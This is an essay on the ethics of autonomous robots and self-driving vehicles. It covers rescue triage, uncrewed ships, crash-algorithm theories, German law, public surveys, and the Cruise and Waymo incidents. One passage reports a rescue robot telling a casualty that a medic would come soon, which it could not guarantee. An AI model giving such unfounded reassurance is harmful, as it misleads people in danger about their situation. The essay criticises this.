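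The robot should therefore leave when the published rule requires it. When it leaves, it should mark the casualty's position, tell the medics that nobody is with her, and leave a radio or sensor if it has one to spare. If the robot is holding up a beam or pressing on a wound, its departure could kill her, so a human should decide whether it goes.

A casualty's right to decide what happens to her body does not include a right to a robot's time, so "Don't leave me" is not a refusal in the usual sense. Her words are still worth passing on because they show that she is awake and can speak. If she says, "Help my daughter first," the robot can give up her place in the queue, but it cannot use her request to move the daughter ahead of strangers in greater need.

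What the robot tells a casualty also matters. In the staged pileup, the robot told the victim that a medic would be there soon, which it could not guarantee, and went to assess others. A woman who believes such a promise might lie still and wait when she could have crawled out or pressed on her own wound. "I have told the medics where you are" is less comforting but safer, provided the message has gone through.

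### Ships that sail on

At sea, the decision to leave can affect a whole crew. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Seafarers also have a duty to rescue people in peacetime. In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) ask how this duty applies when the only vessel nearby has no crew. If its designers gave it no means of helping, the duty to take "all possible measures" may require nothing of it, and it would sail on without attempting a rescue.

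The argument for letting an uncrewed vessel sail past survivors is that it is a weapon, and nobody expects a torpedo or a mine to pick people up. Sparrow and colleagues find this comparison persuasive for simple systems but think it weakens as uncrewed vessels take on more complex work. One of their examples is the Sea Hunter, a 132-foot vessel designed to operate on the open sea for more than a month. They argue that countries should require such vessels to be able to make some contribution to search and rescue.

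This seems right for vessels that do the work of crewed ships. If a navy replaces a ship that would have stopped for survivors with one that cannot, they lose a rescue they could have hoped for, which is not true when a navy uses a torpedo. Missing equipment is a poor excuse here, as it is for a rescue robot built without a microphone. The vessel's contribution could be modest, such as releasing a life raft and reporting a position.

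Submarines are a harder case because a submerged vessel that transmits a signal risks revealing itself to the enemy, as Sparrow and colleagues note. They also note that the US Navy has planned a submarine that could operate for over seventy days without direct human supervision. It would have to decide whether to help without asking anyone. A raft with a delayed beacon might let it leave before the signal starts, but people in cold water could die because of the delay.

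Nearly everyone in the water wants to be rescued, so consent is rarely an obstacle. The exception is a sailor who would rather wait for his own side than become a prisoner. If he waves the vessel away, it can leave him a raft and report his position instead of taking him aboard.

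## How should a self-driving vehicle treat people who never agreed to its risks?

A self-driving vehicle puts everyone in or near it at some risk of injury. Its passengers chose to get in, but the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around it never agreed to the risk, and nobody could have asked them all. Because the vehicle is not there to help these people, its makers cannot defend the risk as a rescuer would.

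Philosophers have mostly studied the rare crash in which the vehicle will hurt somebody whatever it does. A human driver in that situation has a second or less to react, but engineers decide months ahead how a vehicle will respond, so they have time to choose a rule and defend it.

### Should passengers choose for everyone?

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar describes a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall, killing its passenger.

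Millar thinks individual passengers, not designers, should decide what their car does. He argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and doctors leave such decisions to the patient. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should try to restart her heart. A designer who picks one answer for every passenger is as paternalistic as a doctor who treats people without their consent. Millar imagines that a very old passenger might always choose to save the child, while most people might choose not to swerve.

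He wants designers to judge which questions to put to passengers, much as doctors seek express consent only when a decision is serious enough. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, he would also rule out some settings, such as one that makes the car swerve only to avoid males.

Millar's analogy between a car's passenger and a patient who refuses chemotherapy fails because the patient risks only her own life. A reader's comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post offers a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. The child in the road has as much at stake as the passenger but no say in the car's settings.

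This objection applies to only part of the proposal. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen would let users choose settings that sacrifice them for others, but not settings that guarantee their own survival. A user who chooses self-sacrifice gives up only their own protection. Operators can also tell adult passengers the rule before a trip, so that anyone who dislikes it can travel another way.

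Letting buyers choose their car's crash settings might leave even the passengers worse off. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describe an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that drivers would face a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer is safer in a car that puts its own occupants first, whether other cars do the same or minimise total harm. Everyone therefore ends up with the selfish setting, including people who would have minimised harm if others had, and each of them is in more danger than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the same setting should be mandatory for every car.

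### Do pedestrians accept the risk by using the road?

Anyone who crosses a street knows that cars sometimes kill people. Hübner and White suggest we can assume that people who enter traffic have agreed to its inherent risks, while someone sitting in a roadside café has not.

Walking near traffic is at most inferred consent to its risks. A woman who steps onto a crossing mainly shows that she expects the cars to stop. She may also have no other way to get to work, and if her only alternative is to stay at home, crossing doesn't show much willingness to accept the risk. Even if years of walking near human drivers count as accepting the mistakes humans make, a self-driving vehicle may make different ones.

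A weaker argument does not depend on consent. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose view Kauppinen draws on, holds that people have less ground for complaint about a harm if they had ample warning and a real chance to avoid it. A city could publish the routes that driverless vehicles use and require clear markings. This would weaken the complaint of a pedestrian who can easily take another street, but not that of a resident who lives on the route. Consulting residents first, as emergency researchers do, would let both of them raise objections but not block the plan.

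### Does a lower average risk justify deployment?

Supporters of driverless vehicles can argue that pedestrians do not need to consent to something that makes them safer. Kauppinen cites an optimistic estimate that the technology could save over a million lives a year worldwide. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer 2025) discusses a study that found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of crashes. That figure does not measure how many of those crashes a machine would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause.

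Data from driverless taxis are more useful. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for the taxi company Waymo, compared its crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the researchers used crash reports published by American regulators, so outsiders can check part of the work.

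A distance of 56.7 million miles is long enough to measure injury rates but too short to measure death rates. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet exactly as deadly as the average would average 0.68 deaths over that distance and have about an even chance of having none.

A good record also applies only to the conditions in which the vehicles drove. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it can safely handle, such as certain road types, speeds and weather. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car able to drive itself in one domain can do so in others. Results from well-mapped city streets are weak evidence of how a car will perform on icy country lanes.

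A system that reduces total crashes might also shift danger from people inside vehicles to people outside them, as Hölzer points out. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless vehicles would kill 30 occupants and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 55, but pedestrians would be in more danger. Regulators should therefore separately require lower risks for pedestrians and for cyclists. If Waymo's figures are accurate, its vehicles meet that requirement for pedestrian injuries in the cities where it collected them.

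### Should the vehicle protect whoever has the worst chance?

Even a vehicle that makes every group safer needs a rule for crashes it cannot avoid. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He asks what self-interested people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and assumes they would make the worst position as good as possible. The vehicle would apply this *maximin* rule when it cannot avoid a crash.

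1. It estimates each person's probability of survival under each action.
2. It finds the lowest probability for each action.
3. It takes the action whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If actions tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the next lowest. If they tie all the way through, it picks at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) illustrates the rule with an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car carrying one passenger. The survival figures in the table come from that example, and the expected deaths are calculated from them.

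| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the pedestrians | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Maximin tells the car to brake, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. On average, this costs nearly three more lives than swerving.

The rule is attractive because no one has to give up a last slim chance merely because a larger group would benefit. Leben accepts that the verdict is counterintuitive but replies that every moral rule produces such verdicts if people follow it consistently. He also suggests that someone who really did not know which of the five she would be might favour maximin. His later book *Ethics for Robots* extends the approach to search-and-rescue drones and argues that engineers should judge such algorithms by how well they solve the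 problem of cooperation between self-interested beings.

A self-interested person probably would not choose maximin here. With an equal chance of being any of the five people, she would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved. The philosopher Geoff Keeling, who argues against Leben's rule, points out that survival is clearly a basic good, but a *probability* of survival may not be. Leben's bargainers are choosing between gambles on a good, and maximin ranks those gambles only by the prospects of the worst-placed person in each.

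Keeling also notes that if the car knew for certain who would live and die, the rule would save the larger group. Braking would kill the four and swerving would kill the one, so the lowest value would be zero either way. The next lowest would be zero for braking and one for swerving, so the car would swerve. The car would therefore save the four pedestrians if the impact were certain to kill them, but hit them if each had a 5% chance of surviving it. Such a small change in their chance of survival should not make the car stop protecting them.

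A small error in the estimates can have the same effect. If the passenger's chance of survival were 0.05 and the pedestrians' were 0.01, the rule would require the car to swerve, and no vehicle is likely to measure survival chances that precisely. Philosophical Disquisitions also considers whether people might take fewer precautions, since the rule favours whoever is most likely to die. This worry is less serious because such crashes are rare and a seat belt helps in all the others.

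### What does the law of necessity allow?

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio suggested in 2017 that designers start from criminal law. Judges have had to decide when someone may harm one person to save another, and their decisions often reflect a workable compromise between principles that people disagree about. He relied on two English cases about necessity, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to prevent something worse.

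In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two sailors adrift without food killed a sick cabin boy and ate him. The court rejected their defence, asking how anyone could compare the value of lives. In *Re A* (2001), the judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Both would soon have died without the operation, and the weaker twin was preventing the stronger from surviving.

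Santoni de Sio concluded that the law might, in rare circumstances, allow a company to program a vehicle to kill. He considered it unacceptable, however, to program a vehicle to systematically hit people who would otherwise have had no part in the accident. His approach has the advantage of relying on standards that courts already apply. Keeling objected that the argument would not persuade people who disagree about the underlying morality, because it relies on a strong right to life and on the idea that the value of lives cannot be compared. Utilitarians do not accept that either should limit saving the greater number.

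In 2018 Keeling drew a narrower rule from the same cases, which he called the *restricted Pareto principle*. A distribution of harm is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Under the principle, other things being equal, the vehicle may bring about a distribution if it is the only efficient one available. In *Re A*, the operation gave one twin a 90% chance of survival and did not make the other worse off, because that twin would have died anyway. In *Dudley and Stephens*, killing any one of the sailors would have been efficient, so the principle would not have singled out the cabin boy.

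Keeling describes a collision that the principle settles. A driverless car with one passenger comes around a blind bend on a narrow country road and meets a human-driven car travelling much too fast. If the driverless car brakes, the cars collide and both people die. If it swerves off the road, only its passenger dies. Swerving is the only efficient option, because it saves the driver and leaves the passenger no worse off.

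This is a strong argument for swerving. Utilitarians can accept it because fewer people die, and contractualists can accept it because swerving leaves nobody worse off. Keeling thinks that even someone who believes killing is worse than letting die can accept it, since the passenger would have died anyway.

The principle gives no answer if the figures change slightly. Suppose braking would give the passenger a 10% chance of survival and the other driver none, while swerving would give the other driver a 90% chance and the passenger none. Each option is better for one of them and worse for the other, so both are efficient. Swerving would save 0.9 lives on average and braking only 0.1, but the principle does not compare one person's gain with another's loss. It cannot settle Millar's tunnel case for the same reason.

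The principle's main weakness is that a vehicle working with probabilities will seldom find exactly one efficient option, because two different manoeuvres will nearly always give each person at least slightly different chances. Keeling offered the principle as a partial answer and suggested that others could adapt it to uncertainty. Until they do, designers need another rule for most crashes.

### Should bystanders have special protection?

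Gogoll and Müller think the mandatory setting should minimise harm. Much like Harsanyi, they argue that someone who could end up in any position in a crash should want every car to injure as few people as possible.

Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would support the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever her organs would save two or more patients. The lottery, like the yearly draw for fatal experiments, would improve everyone's prospects, yet hardly anybody would accept it.

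Hübner and White argue that harm minimisation ignores the difference between people who are *involved* in a crash and people who are *uninvolved*. A car may minimise harm among the involved, but it should not drive into a café to save people on the road, however many it would save. They describe two ways to distinguish the two groups.

On a rights-based view, a person is uninvolved if the crash would not affect her unless the car acted. Her right not to be harmed by others outweighs other people's right to be saved. On a claims-based view, people are uninvolved if they can legitimately expect to be safe where they are and have not voluntarily entered traffic. They have a stronger claim to protection because they did not take on the dangers of traffic and may not share its benefits.

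The two readings of "involved" can require opposite actions. Suppose a car is about to hit three pedestrians in the road and can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist in the next lane. On the first reading, he is uninvolved because the car would miss him if it stayed on course, so it must not swerve. On the second, he is involved because he chose to ride in traffic, so the car should hit him to save the three. Hübner and White deliberately don't choose between the readings, but a manufacturer has to.

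A vehicle that never leaves its lane is easier for other road users to anticipate, and investigators can more easily work out why it acted as it did. But each reading of the rule has a flaw. The first compares what the car does with what would happen if it did nothing, but a car that constantly adjusts its steering and brakes is always acting. Whether the difference between harming and letting harm happen applies to such a machine also matters for emergency stops. The second reading assumes that people on the road have accepted its risks, which is hard to believe of a child chasing a ball.

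Protection for bystanders also needs a limit. A vehicle should not kill a café customer to save others, but letting a busload of people die to spare her a slight risk of a bruise would be excessive.

### Should it matter who created the danger?

Kauppinen thinks the vehicle should consider why people are in its path. In one of his cases, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. In a second case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs onto an open road, believing it is closed to traffic, and the driver faces the same choice.

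Kauppinen argues that the driver should spare the man on the footpath in the first case, because the students chose to act recklessly and it would be unfair to make a stranger suffer for their fun. Kauppinen would have the driver spare the three runners in the second case, because they could not have known they were creating a danger. They therefore have as strong a right to safety as the man, and the driver should harm as few people as possible. Hübner and White's rule would protect the man in both cases.

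On this account, someone is *liable* to harm in an unavoidable accident if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that her action carried a more than negligible risk of creating such a situation, and could have avoided it without unreasonable burden. If she is liable, directing the harm towards her does not wrong her, even if she does not deserve it.

Kauppinen admits that a vehicle's cameras cannot reliably distinguish a drunk student from a lost runner. He suggests that humans might take over in places where such judgements matter, but accepts that this would probably cause more accidents overall. Requiring a human driver would also rule out driverless taxis in the crowded areas where people use them. Letting the vehicle guess would be even worse, since it could hit a confused child because it had classified her as reckless.

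The account is easier to apply to the vehicle's user, because no one has to guess how she came to be in it. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to travel in a way he knew could endanger others. The programmer, who has no special duty to either of them, should therefore direct the risk to Jerry by default. Since Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen also considers a weighted lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance that the car endangers Jerry rather than Janey.

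Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who have also written on responsibility for such crashes, hold that Jerry acted just as other users of driverless cars do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may free Jerry from blame without making it fair for Janey to suffer for his trip.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre post reaches a similar default for a different reason. Many people think it would be wrong for a driver in the tunnel case to kill the child, but few think it would be wrong for the driver to sacrifice herself, so swerving is less likely to be wrong. However, a self-driving car that swerves sacrifices its passenger, which is different from a driver choosing to give up her own life. A reader also points out that the passenger could be another child.

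That last point also counts against Kauppinen. A child did not choose the trip, and a blind man travelling to hospital may have no reasonable alternative, so neither clearly meets the conditions for liability. Placing the risk on the user by default is therefore most convincing when the user is an adult who knew the rule and could have travelled another way.

Legally requiring cars to sacrifice their occupants to save more lives could also put buyers off. Hübner and White cite research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which most people praised cars that would do this, but a majority said they would not buy one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a requirement could delay adoption long enough to cause more deaths than it prevented. Regulators have to weigh that risk, but only to the extent that driverless cars are safer.

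### Who bears the small risks of ordinary driving?

Self-driving vehicles distribute risk on every trip. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the example of a car that must decide how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. A vehicle may never face a crash with exactly two possible outcomes. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice could usually avoid the dilemma, and that a car too fast to avoid it would probably lack the control to choose.

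The standard method is to choose the action with the best expected outcome. Keeling argues that imagined crashes help to settle what should count towards an outcome's value, for example whether only the amount of harm matters or also who caused it. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that do not exist but still helps to predict how real ones behave.

Speed is a clear example of shared risk. Another reader of the Oxford Uehiro Centre post imagines that manufacturers could prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by limiting cars to 80% of the speed limit, which would make trips 25% longer. Owners who could override this limit would save time by putting others in danger, so, as with the tunnel, the people who gain should not be the only ones who decide.

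In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published a planning algorithm that makes such trade-offs explicit. A planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, the algorithm estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then compares the paths using five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider responsibility, and respect a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers tested the algorithm in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

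An invented case shows how these principles can conflict. A driverless car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, and can keep closer to either. The figures are the serious injuries expected in 100 million such passes.

| Position | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| In the middle | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
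| Close to the lorry | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Keeping close to the lorry gives the lowest total risk. The middle position is best for whoever is worst off and shares the risk most equally. If the designer adds the three measures together, the middle position scores 12 and the position near the lorry scores 15, so the car stays in the middle because the lower score is better. If the designer gives the total five times the weight of each other measure, the scores become 40 and 39, and the car moves towards the lorry. Responsibility might be another reason to move towards the lorry, because the passenger chose to travel by car, but the cyclist also chose to ride.

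A regulator can inspect such weights and a city can debate them, which is an advantage over a system that learns its priorities from training data. But simulations cannot determine what the weights should be.

Sharing each risk equally may not treat people equally over time, either. If 20 such cars each take the middle position as they overtake the same cyclist on her way to work, her risk adds up to 80 on the table's scale, while each car's passenger faces a risk of 3. A fair rule would have to consider the total risk to people who are near these vehicles every day, as well as the risk in the next few seconds.

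### What do public rules require?

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, the authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. When an accident is unavoidable, a vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited weighing victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

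The commission tried to reconcile the ban on offsetting victims with programming that reduces injuries. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom a vehicle will hit. The commission reasoned that if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is at that point in the interest even of those who later die. It compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand, although it will harm a few people and nobody can predict which ones. But it refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency.

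This is close to the ex ante Pareto principle and has the same limits. The argument depends on the programming reducing everyone's risk, which a population-wide average cannot show. Someone who walks everywhere may benefit much less than a commuter, or even face more risk. By the moment of the crash, the vehicle's sensors have also located the person it is about to hit, even if they cannot identify her. Johann Frick holds that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person. On his view, her earlier good prospects would not be enough to justify steering towards her.

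Since 2021, the German Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not specify whether the vehicle should save the larger number of people, or whether it should put a pedestrian before a passenger, so it leaves much of what philosophers dispute to manufacturers and the authorities that approve their vehicles.

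Software may easily obey the ban on weighing personal characteristics and still leave people in unequal danger. Hölzer explains that current systems cannot reliably recognise someone's age, gender or social status, or always count the people present. But sensors have more trouble detecting smaller objects, which puts children at a disadvantage, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A vehicle might therefore detect a child later than an adult, even if its software never gives the child's life less weight. As with triage robots, the public needs separate performance figures for the groups that the system might serve badly.

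### Can a survey stand in for consent?

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in imagined crashes. According to Hölzer, it collected 40 million responses in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents had to choose a side, and many of the choices involved age, gender or social status.

Forcing people to choose whom a car should save can make them seem to hold preferences they would rather not act on. Hölzer describes a study by Bigman and Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that also let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

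Whether participants still preferred to save more lives is less clear. In a 2025 book on regulating self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants wanted to save as many people as possible and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and believes the figures are reversed. If he is right, one of the book's main reasons for thinking the public wants cars to save the larger group is much weaker.

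The sample is also uneven. The researchers grouped countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, but too few people from African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge. Even a perfectly representative sample could not provide the missing consent, because respondents cannot give up other people's rights.

Paulo and Kirchmair favour a method under which a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and fits with well-regarded moral theories. Checking preferences against theories guards against adopting a popular prejudice, but Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair say little about how to balance the two. A rule requiring cars to sacrifice their occupants illustrates the difficulty, since people approve of the rule but refuse to buy cars that follow it.

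Surveys would help more if they covered decisions that vehicles actually make. Every car that overtakes a bicycle has to leave some amount of room, but few will have to choose between a doctor and a homeless man, and none could tell which was which. Researchers could tell people how each passing distance affects risks and travel times, and ask which distances they would accept. They should report cyclists' answers separately, because otherwise a majority made up mostly of car passengers could favour passing cyclists too closely.

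## When is stopping, waiting or doing nothing the right default?

When a self-driving car cannot interpret the road ahead, it usually stops and requests human help. Many software agents also pause when uncertainty is high. Stopping or waiting can cause harm, though engineers favour these defaults because a machine that does nothing seems unlikely to hurt anyone. A stopped car can delay a fire engine, and an injured person can bleed to death while a rescue robot waits.

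### The case for restraint

Most people think it is harder to justify harming someone than to justify failing to help them. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard illustrates this with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital in time. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get out of the way. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. It seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder but acceptable for him to drive on, even though Victor dies and Bob's life is at stake in both versions.

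Woollard explains the difference through ownership. A laptop is not really yours if anybody may use it whenever they like, or if you must type up strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden you. The same goes for your body. The constraint against doing harm forbids other people from interfering with what is yours, and the permission to stand aside means you don't have to use it for them whenever they need it. Neither the constraint nor the permission is absolute, and Woollard thinks people must make substantial sacrifices in emergencies that involve them personally.

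Machines also have a practical reason to hold back, since they often misread situations. A robot that drags a man away when he isn't in danger may injure him needlessly, while one that wrongly stays put usually leaves him no worse off than if it had never arrived. Waiting also allows time to get better information.

### Can a machine do harm, or only cause it?

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, argue that autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than human agents because they have no beliefs or desires to act on. On this view, a machine, like lightning, can kill people without wronging them. Its behaviour can only have better or worse results, so the best world would be one in which machines always produced the best outcome. This does not mean that people may build such machines, because someone who programs a machine to violate a person's rights seems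 to violate those rights himself.

Woollard argues that machines need a constraint against doing harm. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in its path. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will kill the pedestrian if it drives on. One person dies either way, yet it seems clear that the car should stop. The simplest explanation is that driving on would harm the pedestrian, while stopping would only allow the passenger to die.

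It is harder to say who would be doing the harm. A driver can do harm without moving: one who is too frightened to steer away from a pedestrian still counts as having hit him. Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard suggests that existing ideas about action may not determine whether the owner, the manufacturer or the car itself counts as doing what the car does, in which case society may have to adopt a convention. Woollard concludes that such cars need a constraint against doing harm, even though nobody has yet settled its exact form.

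The constraint against harming people should be based on those who stand to be harmed, since their bodies belong to them whether a human or a robot does the harm. Harming someone may also be wrong partly because of the agent's state of mind, such as an intention to use the victim as a tool. But if the constraint depended on that intention, a robot without it might seem permitted to do things that no human may do, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train from killing five others. This would have the absurd result that anyone could make a wrongful act permissible by delegating it to a machine.

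The permission to let harm happen does not easily extend to machines. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car could save the pedestrians by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him, but Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard replies that if the car is empty, it is unclear for whom it would be too demanding. A human driver may refuse to intervene because her body is her own, but that reason does not apply to an empty car, which has no life to protect.

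Killing the motorcyclist may still be wrong because of his rights, a question Woollard sets aside. But if intervening were permissible, technically feasible and safe from lawsuits, governments could require it as a condition of letting such cars on the road. A car with passengers is different. Using it as a barrier would put their bodies at risk, so the constraint against harming people would protect them.

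The general case for doing nothing rests partly on the interests of whoever would have to act, including their interest in leading their own lives. An unoccupied machine has no such interests, so the case is weaker when a machine would do the acting. Its operators can still object that a rescue would wreck an expensive robot or take it away from other casualties.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm also gives a robot little reason to leave the trapped woman under the beam until the surgeon arrives. On Woollard's account, the constraint against doing harm protects people from unwanted interference with what belongs to them, and the robot does not know what she wants. She would bear both the loss of the leg and the extra risk of death, so the robot would not be harming one person to help another. It should decide by her probable wishes and the chance of hearing from her, not by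 which option involves less action.

### How a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition

A driverless vehicle needs a fallback that does not depend on a driver taking over. SAE International, which writes standards for the vehicle industry, calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. A vehicle typically reaches this state in four steps.

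1. It detects a reason to abandon the trip, such as a failed sensor, a collision, or weather outside its operational design domain.
2. Its software selects a manoeuvre. The vehicle may brake hard, stop gently in its lane, or pull over out of traffic.
3. It carries out the manoeuvre with whatever sensors, steering and brakes still work, and switches on its hazard lights.
4. It stays where it is and contacts remote staff, who can help it continue or send someone to collect it.

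Stopping in the lane requires little of a damaged vehicle but leaves an obstacle in the road. Pulling over clears the road, but the vehicle must be able to detect what is around and underneath it.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped for an instant, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

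Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator, along with a law firm's investigation of how the company had dealt with officials.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman. The driverless car in the next lane has tracked both, but its software has not considered that they might collide. |
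| −0.78 | She lands in the driverless car's lane. This is the last moment at which braking could prevent the impact. |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

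Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The car moved again because its software had misjudged where the woman was. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. It therefore selected the response to a side collision, pulling over to the outermost lane, instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not register this. One side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them.

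Nobody could have asked the woman what she needed, but Cruise had remote staff in Arizona. According to the investigation's interview notes, one of them saw and heard the impact, while another saw the car already pulling over. The car had stood still for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for them to intervene.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), pulling over after a collision was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until a human has checked the car (the figure is invented). By the threshold used for the trapped woman, pulling over is then better only if the probability that nobody is in the way is above 99.99% (10,000 divided by 10,001). That much confidence could not be justified when the software had just hit something and lost track of it. Staying still would not have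 freed the woman, so a car that stops after hitting someone must also call for rescue immediately.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car in this collision stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of such a collision within that distance is about 5% if the rate is one per 100 million miles and about 39% if it is one per 10 million, so the higher rate seems more likely.

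The company also handled the aftermath badly. Telling people afterwards what a machine did to them does little good if the company leaves out the worst part. Cruise's investigators found that staff had played or tried to play a full video for officials the next day without mentioning the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably spoiled the video in three meetings. The investigators did not find that anyone had meant to mislead the officials, though they relied mainly on employees' recollections and company records. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. According to the AI Incident Database, Cruise later settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

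### The Waymo cars that stood still

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights and some of the mobile phone network stopped working, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that their choice is safe, the company said in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. But *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo later told a city hearing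 that a surge in requests had delayed its responses, including answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo robotaxis stopped when they could not determine whether it was safe to cross and could not get a quick answer from the people who were supposed to help. The stopped cars held up other traffic. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, who described fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos".

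Asking remote workers for confirmation works well when one car needs it, but a power cut leaves hundreds needing it at once. Suppose 50 workers each take a minute to answer a request. If cars send 80 requests a minute for half an hour, the backlog grows by 30 a minute to 900, and the last car waits 18 minutes (900 ÷ 50). Suppose also that crossing a junction without confirmation when its traffic lights are out carries the same expected loss as blocking it for five minutes. A car should then wait if it can get an answer within a minute, but cross carefully or find somewhere to pull over if the wait is 18 minutes.

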